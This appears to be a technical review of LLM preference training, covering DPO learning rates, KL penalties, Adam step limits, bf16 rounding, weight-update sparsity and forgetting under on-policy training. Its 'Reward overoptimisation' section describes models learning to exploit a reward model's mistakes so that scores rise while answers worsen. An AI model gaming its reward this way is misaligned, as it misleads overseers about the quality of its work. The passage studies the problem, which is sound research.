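The lower learning rate hardly affected the SFT models, but it improved every model after preference training. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual SFT loss lacks an effective KL term. In their derivation, the reference model's log-probability is only a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient or keep the model near its pretrained state. A lower learning rate partly compensates by making each update smaller.

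The same study's results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, are less consistent. The lower rate raised Mistral's score after DPO from 11.7% to 21.6% but cut its score after SimPO from 22.6% to 14.9%. The baselines were public models trained by the SimPO team, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models using different software. Differences other than the learning rate may therefore have affected the comparison.

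If the finding holds, the SFT rate is so much larger than the DPO rate partly because the SFT rate is too high. Lowering the SFT rate while keeping the DPO rate the same reduced the ratio between them from 40 to 10 for Llama and to 2 for Mistral. Much of the difference between the large SFT update and the small DPO update could then come from SFT changing the weights more than necessary.

### Repetitive or meaningless text

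Developers often say they restrain preference training because the model would otherwise produce nonsense. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives this reason for the KL penalty in PPO, but only as background, and does not test it.

In the DPO runs in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, one version of the 70B Llama model, trained to favour answers that express what the study calls self-expression values, ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 fixed this. The higher β reduces the gap needed for a 90% prediction from 44 nats to 11, so the gradients shrink much sooner. A lower learning rate might also have worked, but the paper reports only the change to β. The 8B model and the other 70B versions didn't need the change, so a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ isn't enough on its own to cause a collapse.

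Answers can also become too long. Lambert notes that a reward model may score wordy, confident-sounding text too highly. Length normalisation is one way to counter this.

Chegini and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps PPO from finding better answers further from the SFT model. They averaged the weights of two SFT models and penalised distance from this average instead of from the starting model. Training then reached a higher KL divergence, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary PPO in 51% to 57% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test questions. The lower figure is close to the 50% expected by chance. The experiment changed both the reference model and the distance travelled, so it doesn't show that a larger distance alone would have helped.

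### Reward overoptimisation

A more general reason to stop early is that a reward model only approximates what people want. Training improves the answers at first but eventually leads to overoptimisation, in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and its score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised model may also score highly on new prompts, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on them. More training prompts would therefore reduce overfitting but wouldn't fix overoptimisation.

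Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that shows the effect. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one for reinforcement learning and kept the other to check the results. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

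This test probably detects the problem late. The two reward models were trained on the same kind of data, so they are likely to share some mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly. A model that exploited a shared mistake would keep improving on both scores, even if people had begun to find its answers worse.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. Summaries got worse in the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, and a similar rise and fall showed up a year later in the Olmo 3 sweep, which used much more capable models. Lambert lists attempted remedies, including larger models, different optimisers and groups of reward models that jointly score answers. He still considers overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

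He also says that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. A run with a weak penalty might overoptimise within 500 steps, while one with a strong penalty might still be improving after 2,000.

### Loss of earlier skills

Preference training can also weaken abilities that the model already had. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its performance on public language benchmarks fell. Lambert explains that the developers responded by adding a second term to the RLHF objective:

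J = average of [reward − KL penalty] + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining text x.

The new term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. A related method for DPO adds a loss that keeps the preferred answers probable. Both let developers protect particular abilities without lowering the learning rate, which would shrink every step.

Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that SFT sometimes does more damage than the alignment stage. Their models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average over the full pipeline. SFT caused most of that fall and most of an increase in agreement with stereotypes, but PPO or DPO caused most of the rise in leaked personal information. A lower learning rate in the alignment stage might have reduced the leaks, but it couldn't have prevented most of the loss in truthfulness.

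### Limited preference data

Small datasets are another reason to stop early. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually came at the end of the first epoch. Each prompt had one preferred answer, which was paired with each of three rejected ones, so the model saw every preferred answer three times in a single epoch.

Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment shows that extra pairs can fail to help. With 65 pairs from 65 poems, DPO improved the model's score slightly, by 0.28 points, which was about as large as the random variation between samples. When they added more rejected answers to make 325 pairs from the same number of poems, DPO gave no improvement over the SFT model. They conclude that the model saw the same few prompts too often. However, one epoch took about 41 updates on the larger set, compared with 9 on the smaller set,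 so the model may have trained for too long at that learning rate.

Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. DPO fits the same kind of comparisons directly, so it makes sense to be equally careful about overfitting with DPO.

### Tested settings and inherited defaults

Many projects take their settings from earlier ones. Li and colleagues chose values that existing open-source code recommended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* copies its DPO recipe from Olmo 3 7B and follows the recommended range for each of the other losses it uses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with what it describes as a standard pipeline, which includes a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.1 and three epochs.

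Even projects that run sweeps often search a narrow range. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports sweeps of the DPO learning rate and β near the defaults from earlier work. Every DPO run lasted one epoch, although the project did vary the number of epochs for SFT. Wang and colleagues tested lower SFT learning rates but did not change the DPO settings.

A narrow search can show that a default works better than nearby values, but it can't rule out a much higher rate combined with a larger β, a bigger batch or fewer pairs. That possibility is worth taking seriously because most of the Llama runs at 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the usual DPO rate, finished without collapsing. The evidence for limiting the total amount of preference training is stronger. Bai and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and the Olmo 3 developers used different losses, models and data, and all found a point beyond which more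 training stopped helping or did harm.

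## How far can such a run move a weight, and what does rounding hide?

The learning rate and the number of updates limit how far a weight can move, whatever the loss, the reward or the value of β. With common DPO settings, this limit is so low that saving the model in bf16 rounds many weights back to their original values.

### Adam's step

For each weight, Adam keeps one running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

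m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t,

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t².

The decay rates β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, have nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty or DPO. Both averages start at 0, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t to correct for the low start. The corrected averages are m̂ and v̂, and the update is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

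On the first step, m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so the weight moves by η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient stays constant, every later step is also η. If it fluctuates around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, the average step is about |μ|/√(μ² + σ²) times η, which is never more than η. If the gradient is pure noise, most of the noise cancels in m, and a typical step is about 0.23η.

A step can exceed η when gradients suddenly grow, because m adapts over about 10 steps and v over about 1,000. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* proves a limit on this. Both m̂ and v̂ are weighted averages over past steps. For every past step, the weight in v̂ is at least c times the weight in m̂, where c approaches (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) in a long run. Since an average of squares is at least the square of the average, v̂ ≥ c m̂², and so

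|step| ≤ η √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)).

This limit is 10η for the usual decay rates and 1.41η for β₂ = 0.95, a common choice in pretraining. Bias correction lowers the limit early in a run, and with the usual rates it is still only 6.2η at step 477.

A step approaches the limit only after an unusual sequence of gradients. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by constant large ones, the step peaked at 6.57η. The paper argues that real training has no such stretches of near-zero gradients, because about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at every step. But a nonzero gradient can still be near zero, and the paper doesn't measure the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ during training.

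AdamW also shrinks each weight by ηλ|w| per step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.02, the shrinkage is only 0.002η per step.

### From one step to a whole run

If each step is as large as its learning rate η_t and all steps go in the same direction, the weight moves by Σ η_t. If the directions are random, the typical distance is √(Σ η_t²). At a constant rate over T steps, these distances are Tη and √T η, so doubling the length of the run doubles the first but raises the second by only 41%. The second formula also works for Adam with noisy gradients. Adam's steps are then smaller than η, but each gradient influences about ten later steps, so neighbouring steps tend to go in the same direction, and the two effects roughly cancel.

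Take the 477-update epoch on UltraFeedback, with its batches of 128, and suppose the learning rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and falls to zero in a straight line. Its average is half the peak, so a weight whose steps all agree moves

477 × ½ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The average of the squared rates is a third of the squared peak, so a weight that wanders typically moves

√(477/3) × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁶.

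A linear warm-up at the start changes neither result. The table compares this run with two others that have the same schedule.

| Peak rate | Updates | Distance if all steps agree | As a share of a 0.02 weight | Typical distance if steps wander | As a share of a 0.02 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 477 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,431 (three epochs) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% |
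| 2 × 10⁻⁵, a common SFT rate | 477 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 24% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3% |

A weight of 0.02 is slightly larger than average. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177 for five models with 0.5B to 7B parameters.

Since the same limit applies to every weight, it also limits the relative norm of the whole update. For a model whose root-mean-square weight is 0.02, one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁷ can change the weights by at most about 0.6% of their norm. This holds even for a loss with no finite minimum, such as DPO on pairs with clear winners. The limit isn't strict, because Adam's steps can exceed η, but a weight's gradients would have to keep growing to move it far past the limit. Under DPO, gradients tend to shrink instead, because each pair's gradient gets smaller as its gap widens.

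Real gradients usually contain both a steady signal and noise. If the signal is a tenth the size of the noise, the weight drifts about 10% of the maximum distance, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly twice as far as noise alone typically moves it. A few hundred steps are enough for a weak but consistent signal to move a weight farther than the noise does.

Weights can still move far at a low learning rate if the run has enough updates. Li and colleagues made 9,000 to 38,000 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Over that many updates, the same schedule would let a weight move between 9 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, possibly further than in the UltraFeedback run, which used a learning rate 25 times higher.

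### Spacing between bf16 values

A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. The SFT model's weights are normally stored in bf16, so each weight starts on one of these values and has to move at least half a gap to round to a different one.

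| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Movement needed to change the stored value | Longest movement in the UltraFeedback run, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| 0.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 |

The whole epoch can move a weight of 0.02 by at most about one gap between representable values. Its stored value changes only if it moves more than half that far, and wandering alone would take it about a tenth of the way there. A weight of 0.001 needs to move only 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, so wandering alone would change the stored value of a little over half of such weights.

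Rounding can also exaggerate the changes it doesn't erase. If a weight of 0.02 moves by 7 × 10⁻⁵, the saved value changes by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The difference between two bf16 checkpoints therefore contains many zeros where the weights moved slightly, and some entries that are too large.

The irregular pattern of zeros and jumps also affects the rank of the update. Suppose training added the same small constant to every entry of a matrix, a change of rank 1. After rounding, only some entries would change, by amounts that depend on the original weights, and the stored difference would usually have a much higher rank. Rounding may partly explain the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found in DPO and KTO updates, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on tasks such as mathematics and tool use, and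 found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tested.

### A 32-bit copy or direct bf16 updates

Most training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights for the optimiser and rounds it to bf16 for each computation. Steps too small to change the bf16 value still add up in the master copy. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight of 0.02 needs about 122 full steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes.

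To save memory, some developers drop the master copy and update the bf16 weights directly. Rounding to the nearest value then erases any step smaller than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, so these small steps never add up. Even if all 477 steps pushed in the same direction, the weight of 0.02 would never move. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.00024 could change, or roughly 1% of the weights in a model like Llama-3.2-3B.

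*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* compares the two methods in DPO runs with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 61,141 UltraFeedback pairs. The runs used β = 0.1, batches of 8 and a constant learning rate. When all 16 of the model's blocks (groups of layers) were trained, the learning rate that gave the lowest final training loss was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with a master copy and 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ with direct bf16 updates, or 32 times as high. In SFT of a similar model, the best rate was about six to eight times higher with direct updates than with a master copy.

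The best learning rate η also falls as developers train more blocks. With k blocks, it falls roughly as 1/k when there is a master copy, but only as 1/√k under direct bf16 updates. The paper explains the difference by assuming that the best rate keeps the loss reduction per step about the same for any k. With a master copy, the reduction is proportional to kη, so η must fall as 1/k. With direct updates, a lower rate makes each weight update smaller and also causes rounding to erase more of them. The share of updates that still change a weight is roughly proportional to η, so the loss reduction is proportional to kη², and η must fall as 1/√k.

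A test with stochastic rounding also supports this explanation. This method rounds a value up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that small steps are kept on average. When the researchers used it for SFT with direct bf16 updates, the best learning rate dropped to about the same level as with a master copy and again fell in proportion to 1/k. Keeping the gradients and Adam's averages in 32 bits while rounding the weights to the nearest value had no such effect.

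These results are evidence against the idea that DPO uses low learning rates because bf16 rounding makes them work better. The best rate is even lower when a master copy preserves small steps. But these rates gave the best training loss on one small model, and may not give the best answers.

The number of updates also matters. With batches of 8, one epoch takes about 7,600 steps. At a constant learning rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, a weight could move up to 1.3 × 10⁻³, about 11 times as far as in the run with batches of 128, although the learning rate is only a third as high.

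Losing most of the small steps doesn't seem to hurt performance much if the learning rate is high enough to compensate. In RLVR on school mathematics problems, the two methods reached similar peak rewards, each at its best learning rate. In SFT on code, both methods scored 64.0% on HumanEval, a programming test, when training all the blocks.

### Single steps and whole runs

Recent work on weight synchronisation shows the effect of rounding more directly. Large reinforcement learning systems often train the model on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they must regularly send the new weights across. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted the weights that changed between transfers while they trained a 30B Qwen3 model with several reinforcement learning algorithms. None of their runs used preference data, but rounding works the same way.

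In a run with GRPO, they counted the changes from the same training in four number formats:

| Format | Weights that changed between transfers |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 has the same number of bits as bf16 but uses three more of them for the fraction, so it can record smaller changes. Nearly all the sparsity in these transfers appears when the system converts the master copy to a shorter format. Systems that send only the changed bf16 values can cut this traffic by a factor of about 100.

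*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* likewise reports that about 99% of bf16 weights stay the same at each step. These figures are much higher than the sparsity of published models because they cover one or a few steps rather than a whole run. If a random 1% of weights changed at each step and never changed back, fewer than 1% would be unchanged after 477 steps, but in the published RLVR models between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged.

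One reason is that many of the same weights change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth transfer, about three-quarters of the positions that changed had already changed in an earlier transfer. They describe this as a persistent "hot" subspace. Small weights could produce much the same pattern, and they could also produce the overlap between separate runs.

The single-step figures also suggest that most weights don't move steadily in one direction. The median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is about 0.018, where the bf16 gap is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. At a learning rate η of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of that size moving by η in the same direction at every step would cross a rounding boundary about every 41 steps, so roughly 2.4% of such weights would change at each step. In a run of that model with a 32-bit master copy, fewer than 0.6% of all weights changed per step. Most weights must therefore move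 by much less than η at each step, or move back and forth so that the steps cancel before the weight reaches a boundary.

### What the sparsity counts measure

The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ that Mukherjee and colleagues used can hide stored changes only in weights below about 0.002. It hid changes in 24% of the Eurus KTO model's weights, so at least 24% of its weights must be this small. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of weights this small is closer to 9%. The same training could therefore produce different sparsity in two models because one started with smaller weights.

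If rounding causes most of the sparsity, larger steps or a finer format should remove it. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RLVR and found that the sparsity largely disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, which removed the sparsity entirely without changing performance.

The most relevant test for preference training is in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. At six points during DPO, the researchers held the weights and update directions fixed and calculated what share of the weights one direct bf16 update would change at different learning rates. The share rose roughly in proportion to the learning rate, then levelled off. Because only the learning rate varied, rounding alone can explain the differences in that share.

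We can also estimate how sparse the weight changes from a whole DPO run should look. We assume the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a median magnitude of 0.012, which closely matches the published figures for Llama-3.2-3B. We start each weight at a bf16 value, update a 32-bit copy of it 477 times, and then round the result to the nearest bf16 value.

| Movement of every weight | Unchanged at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Unchanged at a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
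|---|---|---|
| Wanders only | 92% | 13% |
| Wanders and drifts a tenth of the maximum | 80% | 2% |
| All steps agree | 8% | almost none |

Before rounding, every weight moves in all six cases. By the strictest count, preference training left between 59% and 88% of the weights unchanged in published models that started from an SFT or instruction-tuned model. That is about what we'd expect at the common DPO learning rate if every weight wandered and most also drifted a little. At the common SFT learning rate, wandering alone would leave 13% unchanged, and the three SFT models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had 6% to 15% unchanged. The published runs had different learning rates, lengths and weight distributions, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it shows that the learning rate alone could explain the gap in sparsity between SFT and DPO.

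In a short run at a low learning rate, rounding alone can leave most weights visibly unchanged. The calculation above gives 80% to 92% sparsity without any steering towards particular weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't explain sparsity by itself, because their training software keeps Adam's averages and the sums of gradients in 32 bits. They conclude that RLVR must also steer where visible changes occur. That doesn't follow for a run like this one. A 32-bit copy preserves small steps, but the steps must still add up to half a gap before a change is visible, and for most weights they don't over 477 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

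The argument is stronger for long runs. After 3,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight that moves up or down at random typically ends up 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ from its starting point, which is more than enough to change the stored value of a 0.02 weight. If most weights of that size were still unchanged, their steps would have to be unusually small or cancel more than they would by chance.

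Training does move the weights only a short distance, but most of them appear unchanged largely because of bf16 rounding. In the master copy, almost all of them change. The model that people use computes with the bf16 values, so a weight that moves by less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values stays the same in that model, and the movement has no effect on its answers.

This helps explain why Mukherjee and colleagues could freeze the unchanged weights and lose nothing. If their training computed with bf16 weights, as is usual, updates to a weight that never left its original bf16 value had no effect on the first run, so freezing that weight in the second would make almost no difference. The second run therefore only really tests the effect of freezing on weights that changed and later returned, or whose changes fell within the tolerance.

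## Why do updates stay small when there is no KL penalty?

The learning rate limits how far a weight can move, but the range below that limit is wide. In the UltraFeedback epoch from the last section, a weight moves nearly 20 times as far if all its steps go in the same direction as it does if their directions are random. Runs such as DAPO have no KL penalty to pull the weights back, so something else must determine where in this range they end up. The two main candidates researchers have proposed are the source of the training answers and the structure of the pretrained weights.

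### Reweighting the model's own answers

In on-policy training, the model samples answers, and the updates make the better ones more likely. SFT usually trains the model to copy answers from people or another model, and the model being trained might rarely have given those answers itself.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two are correct. Many policies would always answer correctly, but some are much closer to the original than others:

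| Policy | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (correct) | Third answer (correct) | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Nearest correct policy | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Always the second answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Always the third answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule. Let p be the starting policy, p(S) its total probability of a correct answer, and p_S the same policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

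KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S).

Here p(S) is 0.4, so every policy that gives only correct answers is at least −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats from the starting model, and only p_S is that close. A policy that always gives the third answer is log 4 = 1.39 nats farther away. We can sample from p_S by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers.

With β = 0, the training objective scores all of these correct policies equally, so any tendency to reach one near the starting model must come from the training process. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the correct policy nearest the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers almost completely, and that the set of possible policies has a certain geometric property. They acknowledge that neural networks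 generally lack this property.

Ordinary gradient steps don't reach the nearest policy even in the three-answer example. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, the average gradient changes the three scores in the proportions −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The second answer gains on the third because the model samples it more often. With very small steps, once the model is right 99% of the time, it gives the second answer 95% of the time and the third only 4%. Its KL from the starting model is then 1.02 nats, compared with 0.86 for the nearest policy with the same success rate. On-policy training still ends up fairly close, since a model that learned to give the third answer 99% of the time would be 2.23 nats away.

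This explains why the outputs change little, but it doesn't fully explain why the weights do. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the weights need little updating when the model already assigns a high probability to the answers it is trained on. Such answers do tend to produce small gradients, but Adam largely cancels the size of the gradients, so the steps aren't necessarily small.

A better argument is that on-policy gradients vary more in direction from step to step. If a model trains on its own answers without filtering, the gradient of their log-probability averages exactly zero, because the answers already appear as often as the model predicts. Rewards add a signal, but it may be weak compared with the noise. Training on another model's answers usually moves the weights in a consistent direction, even if those answers are no better than the model's own. In the previous section's estimate,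 steps that kept changing direction left 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while steps that all went the same way left only 8% unchanged. Real runs fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from this argument.

### On-policy data and forgetting

The main evidence for the on-policy account comes from experiments on forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a 7B robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they used both SFT and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The SFT answers came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping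 older skills.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on other tasks. SFT reached similar scores only by losing performance on other tasks, most sharply in mathematics. A difference in learning rate probably doesn't explain this, because the language-model sweeps covered overlapping ranges, 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning.

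The two methods also differ in whether they use wrong answers. Reinforcement learning makes wrong answers less likely, while SFT never sees them. Lai and colleagues had credited these negative examples with preventing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors on the science task by comparing four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
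|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, which are resampled as training proceeds. At the same task performance, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, stayed much closer to the starting model in KL than SFT and SimPO did. In this experiment, the source of the answers affected KL more than the presence of negative examples did.

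For a more controlled test, they trained a small three-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so the task had many correct policies, like the three-answer example. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning followed the same curve. In the language models, the fit explained 71% of the variation.

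In the digit task, the nearest correct policy could also be calculated and used to label the SFT data. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the amount of forgetting depends on the target distribution rather than on anything special about reinforcement learning.

These experiments provide much less evidence about the size of the weight change. In the digit task, weight changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure. Some runs with large weight changes produced little forgetting, and some with small changes produced a lot. So even if on-policy training keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original, we can't infer that it keeps the weights equally close.

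### Exceptions to the KL pattern

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL predicts forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and the arithmetic game Countdown, all with checkable answers. One version of SFT used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Another, Self-SFT, used correct answers generated by the starting model.

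The table gives results for the two smaller models. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, so a negative value is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: loss | SFT: KL | SFT: loss | GRPO: KL | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
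| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the SFT version with the higher KL had less forgetting. Across all the results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. That is well below the 0.96 from the digit task and the 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues' language models.

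The comparison is a little unfair to the KL account, because Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of hundreds and estimated each value from only 100 examples, while the digit experiment stayed within one task. Still, KL clearly isn't a universal scale for forgetting. Qwen lost 0.9 points after GRPO on arithmetic, with a KL of 34.9, but lost 14 points after Self-SFT on knowledge questions, with a KL of only 3.0.

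*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization (2026)* gives a plausible reason by proving a bound on forgetting that depends on KL measured on the earlier task, not the new one. Low KL on the new task therefore protects old skills only if the two tasks have similar data.

The Self-SFT results are also hard to explain with the simplest version of the on-policy account. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow p_S, the nearest correct policy, so training on them should bring the model close to p_S. Yet Self-SFT moved Llama almost ten times as far in KL as GRPO did on knowledge questions, probably because the dataset had at most five answers per prompt. Training repeatedly on the same few answers makes them more likely and all other correct answers less likely, so the model may move well past p_S. Fresh samples correct for this because an answer the model already gives too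 often is not automatically included in the next batch.

When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached about the same accuracy or better on the new task with little or no forgetting. The data doesn't have to be perfectly on-policy, but one set of answers from the starting model isn't enough. They also tried lowering the learning rate for Self-SFT from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even after ten epochs.

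On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee a nearby result either. *Denser ≠ Better (2026)* studies a method in which the model writes the answers but learns from a teacher that sees extra context. The teacher supplies target probabilities for each token, which may lead away from the nearest successful policy. In the paper's derivation, this mismatch adds to the KL divergence. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from anything it already did.

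### Training on familiar and unfamiliar answers

Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to testing how data affects the weights themselves. They compared how many stored weights stayed unchanged after training on familiar and unfamiliar answers, and concluded that familiar data is a main reason for sparse updates.

| Trained model | Method and data | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after rejection sampling | SFT on the model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
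| RAFT++ | SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled repeatedly | 69.4% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO on unfamiliar answers | 7.7% |

The first row shows that SFT can leave most stored weights unchanged. The published Eurus-2 SFT model started from the same Qwen model but was trained on different data, which left no more than 15% of its weights unchanged. So the loss function alone doesn't explain the usual contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning.

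But the first two rows are in the opposite order from what the on-policy account predicts. RAFT++ keeps collecting new answers, so its data should stay closer to the model, yet it changed over three times as many weights as a single round of sampling did. Perhaps it trained for longer or at a higher learning rate. Zephyr is also weak evidence, because its dense change may include changes from SFT as well as DPO.

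Most of these comparisons use public checkpoints, whose learning rates and run lengths also differ. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports the learning rates for the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison. The three SFT models were trained at 2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, while two KTO models were trained at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4 to 40 times lower. By the rough calculation in the last section, a 40-fold difference could explain almost the whole gap between 91% and 7%, even if every weight only moved at random.

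SFT runs also differ greatly from one another. In MiniMath, 60% of the weights stayed unchanged, but Wu and colleagues found that only 12% did in another SFT model, which started from the same distilled 1.5B model and was trained on mathematics. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that about 20% of the weights moved by more than 10⁻⁵ in reinforcement learning, compared with 93% in SFT. A gap like this could come from the data, the learning rate or both.

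More controlled tests suggest that training settings strongly affect how many weights change, even with on-policy data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* varied how often the model generated new answers during reinforcement learning. Even when the model trained on each batch of answers for 32 steps, over 98.5% of the stored weights stayed the same at each step. Raising the learning rate changed more of them. The reused answers still came from a recent version of the same model, so this is a much milder test than training on another model's answers.

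The optimiser can matter even more. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), RLVR with AdamW changed about 10% of Qwen3-8B's weights. Plain gradient descent, which gives all the weights the same learning rate, changed only 0.01% and still performed competitively. This thousandfold difference suggests that on-policy data doesn't by itself determine how many weights must change.

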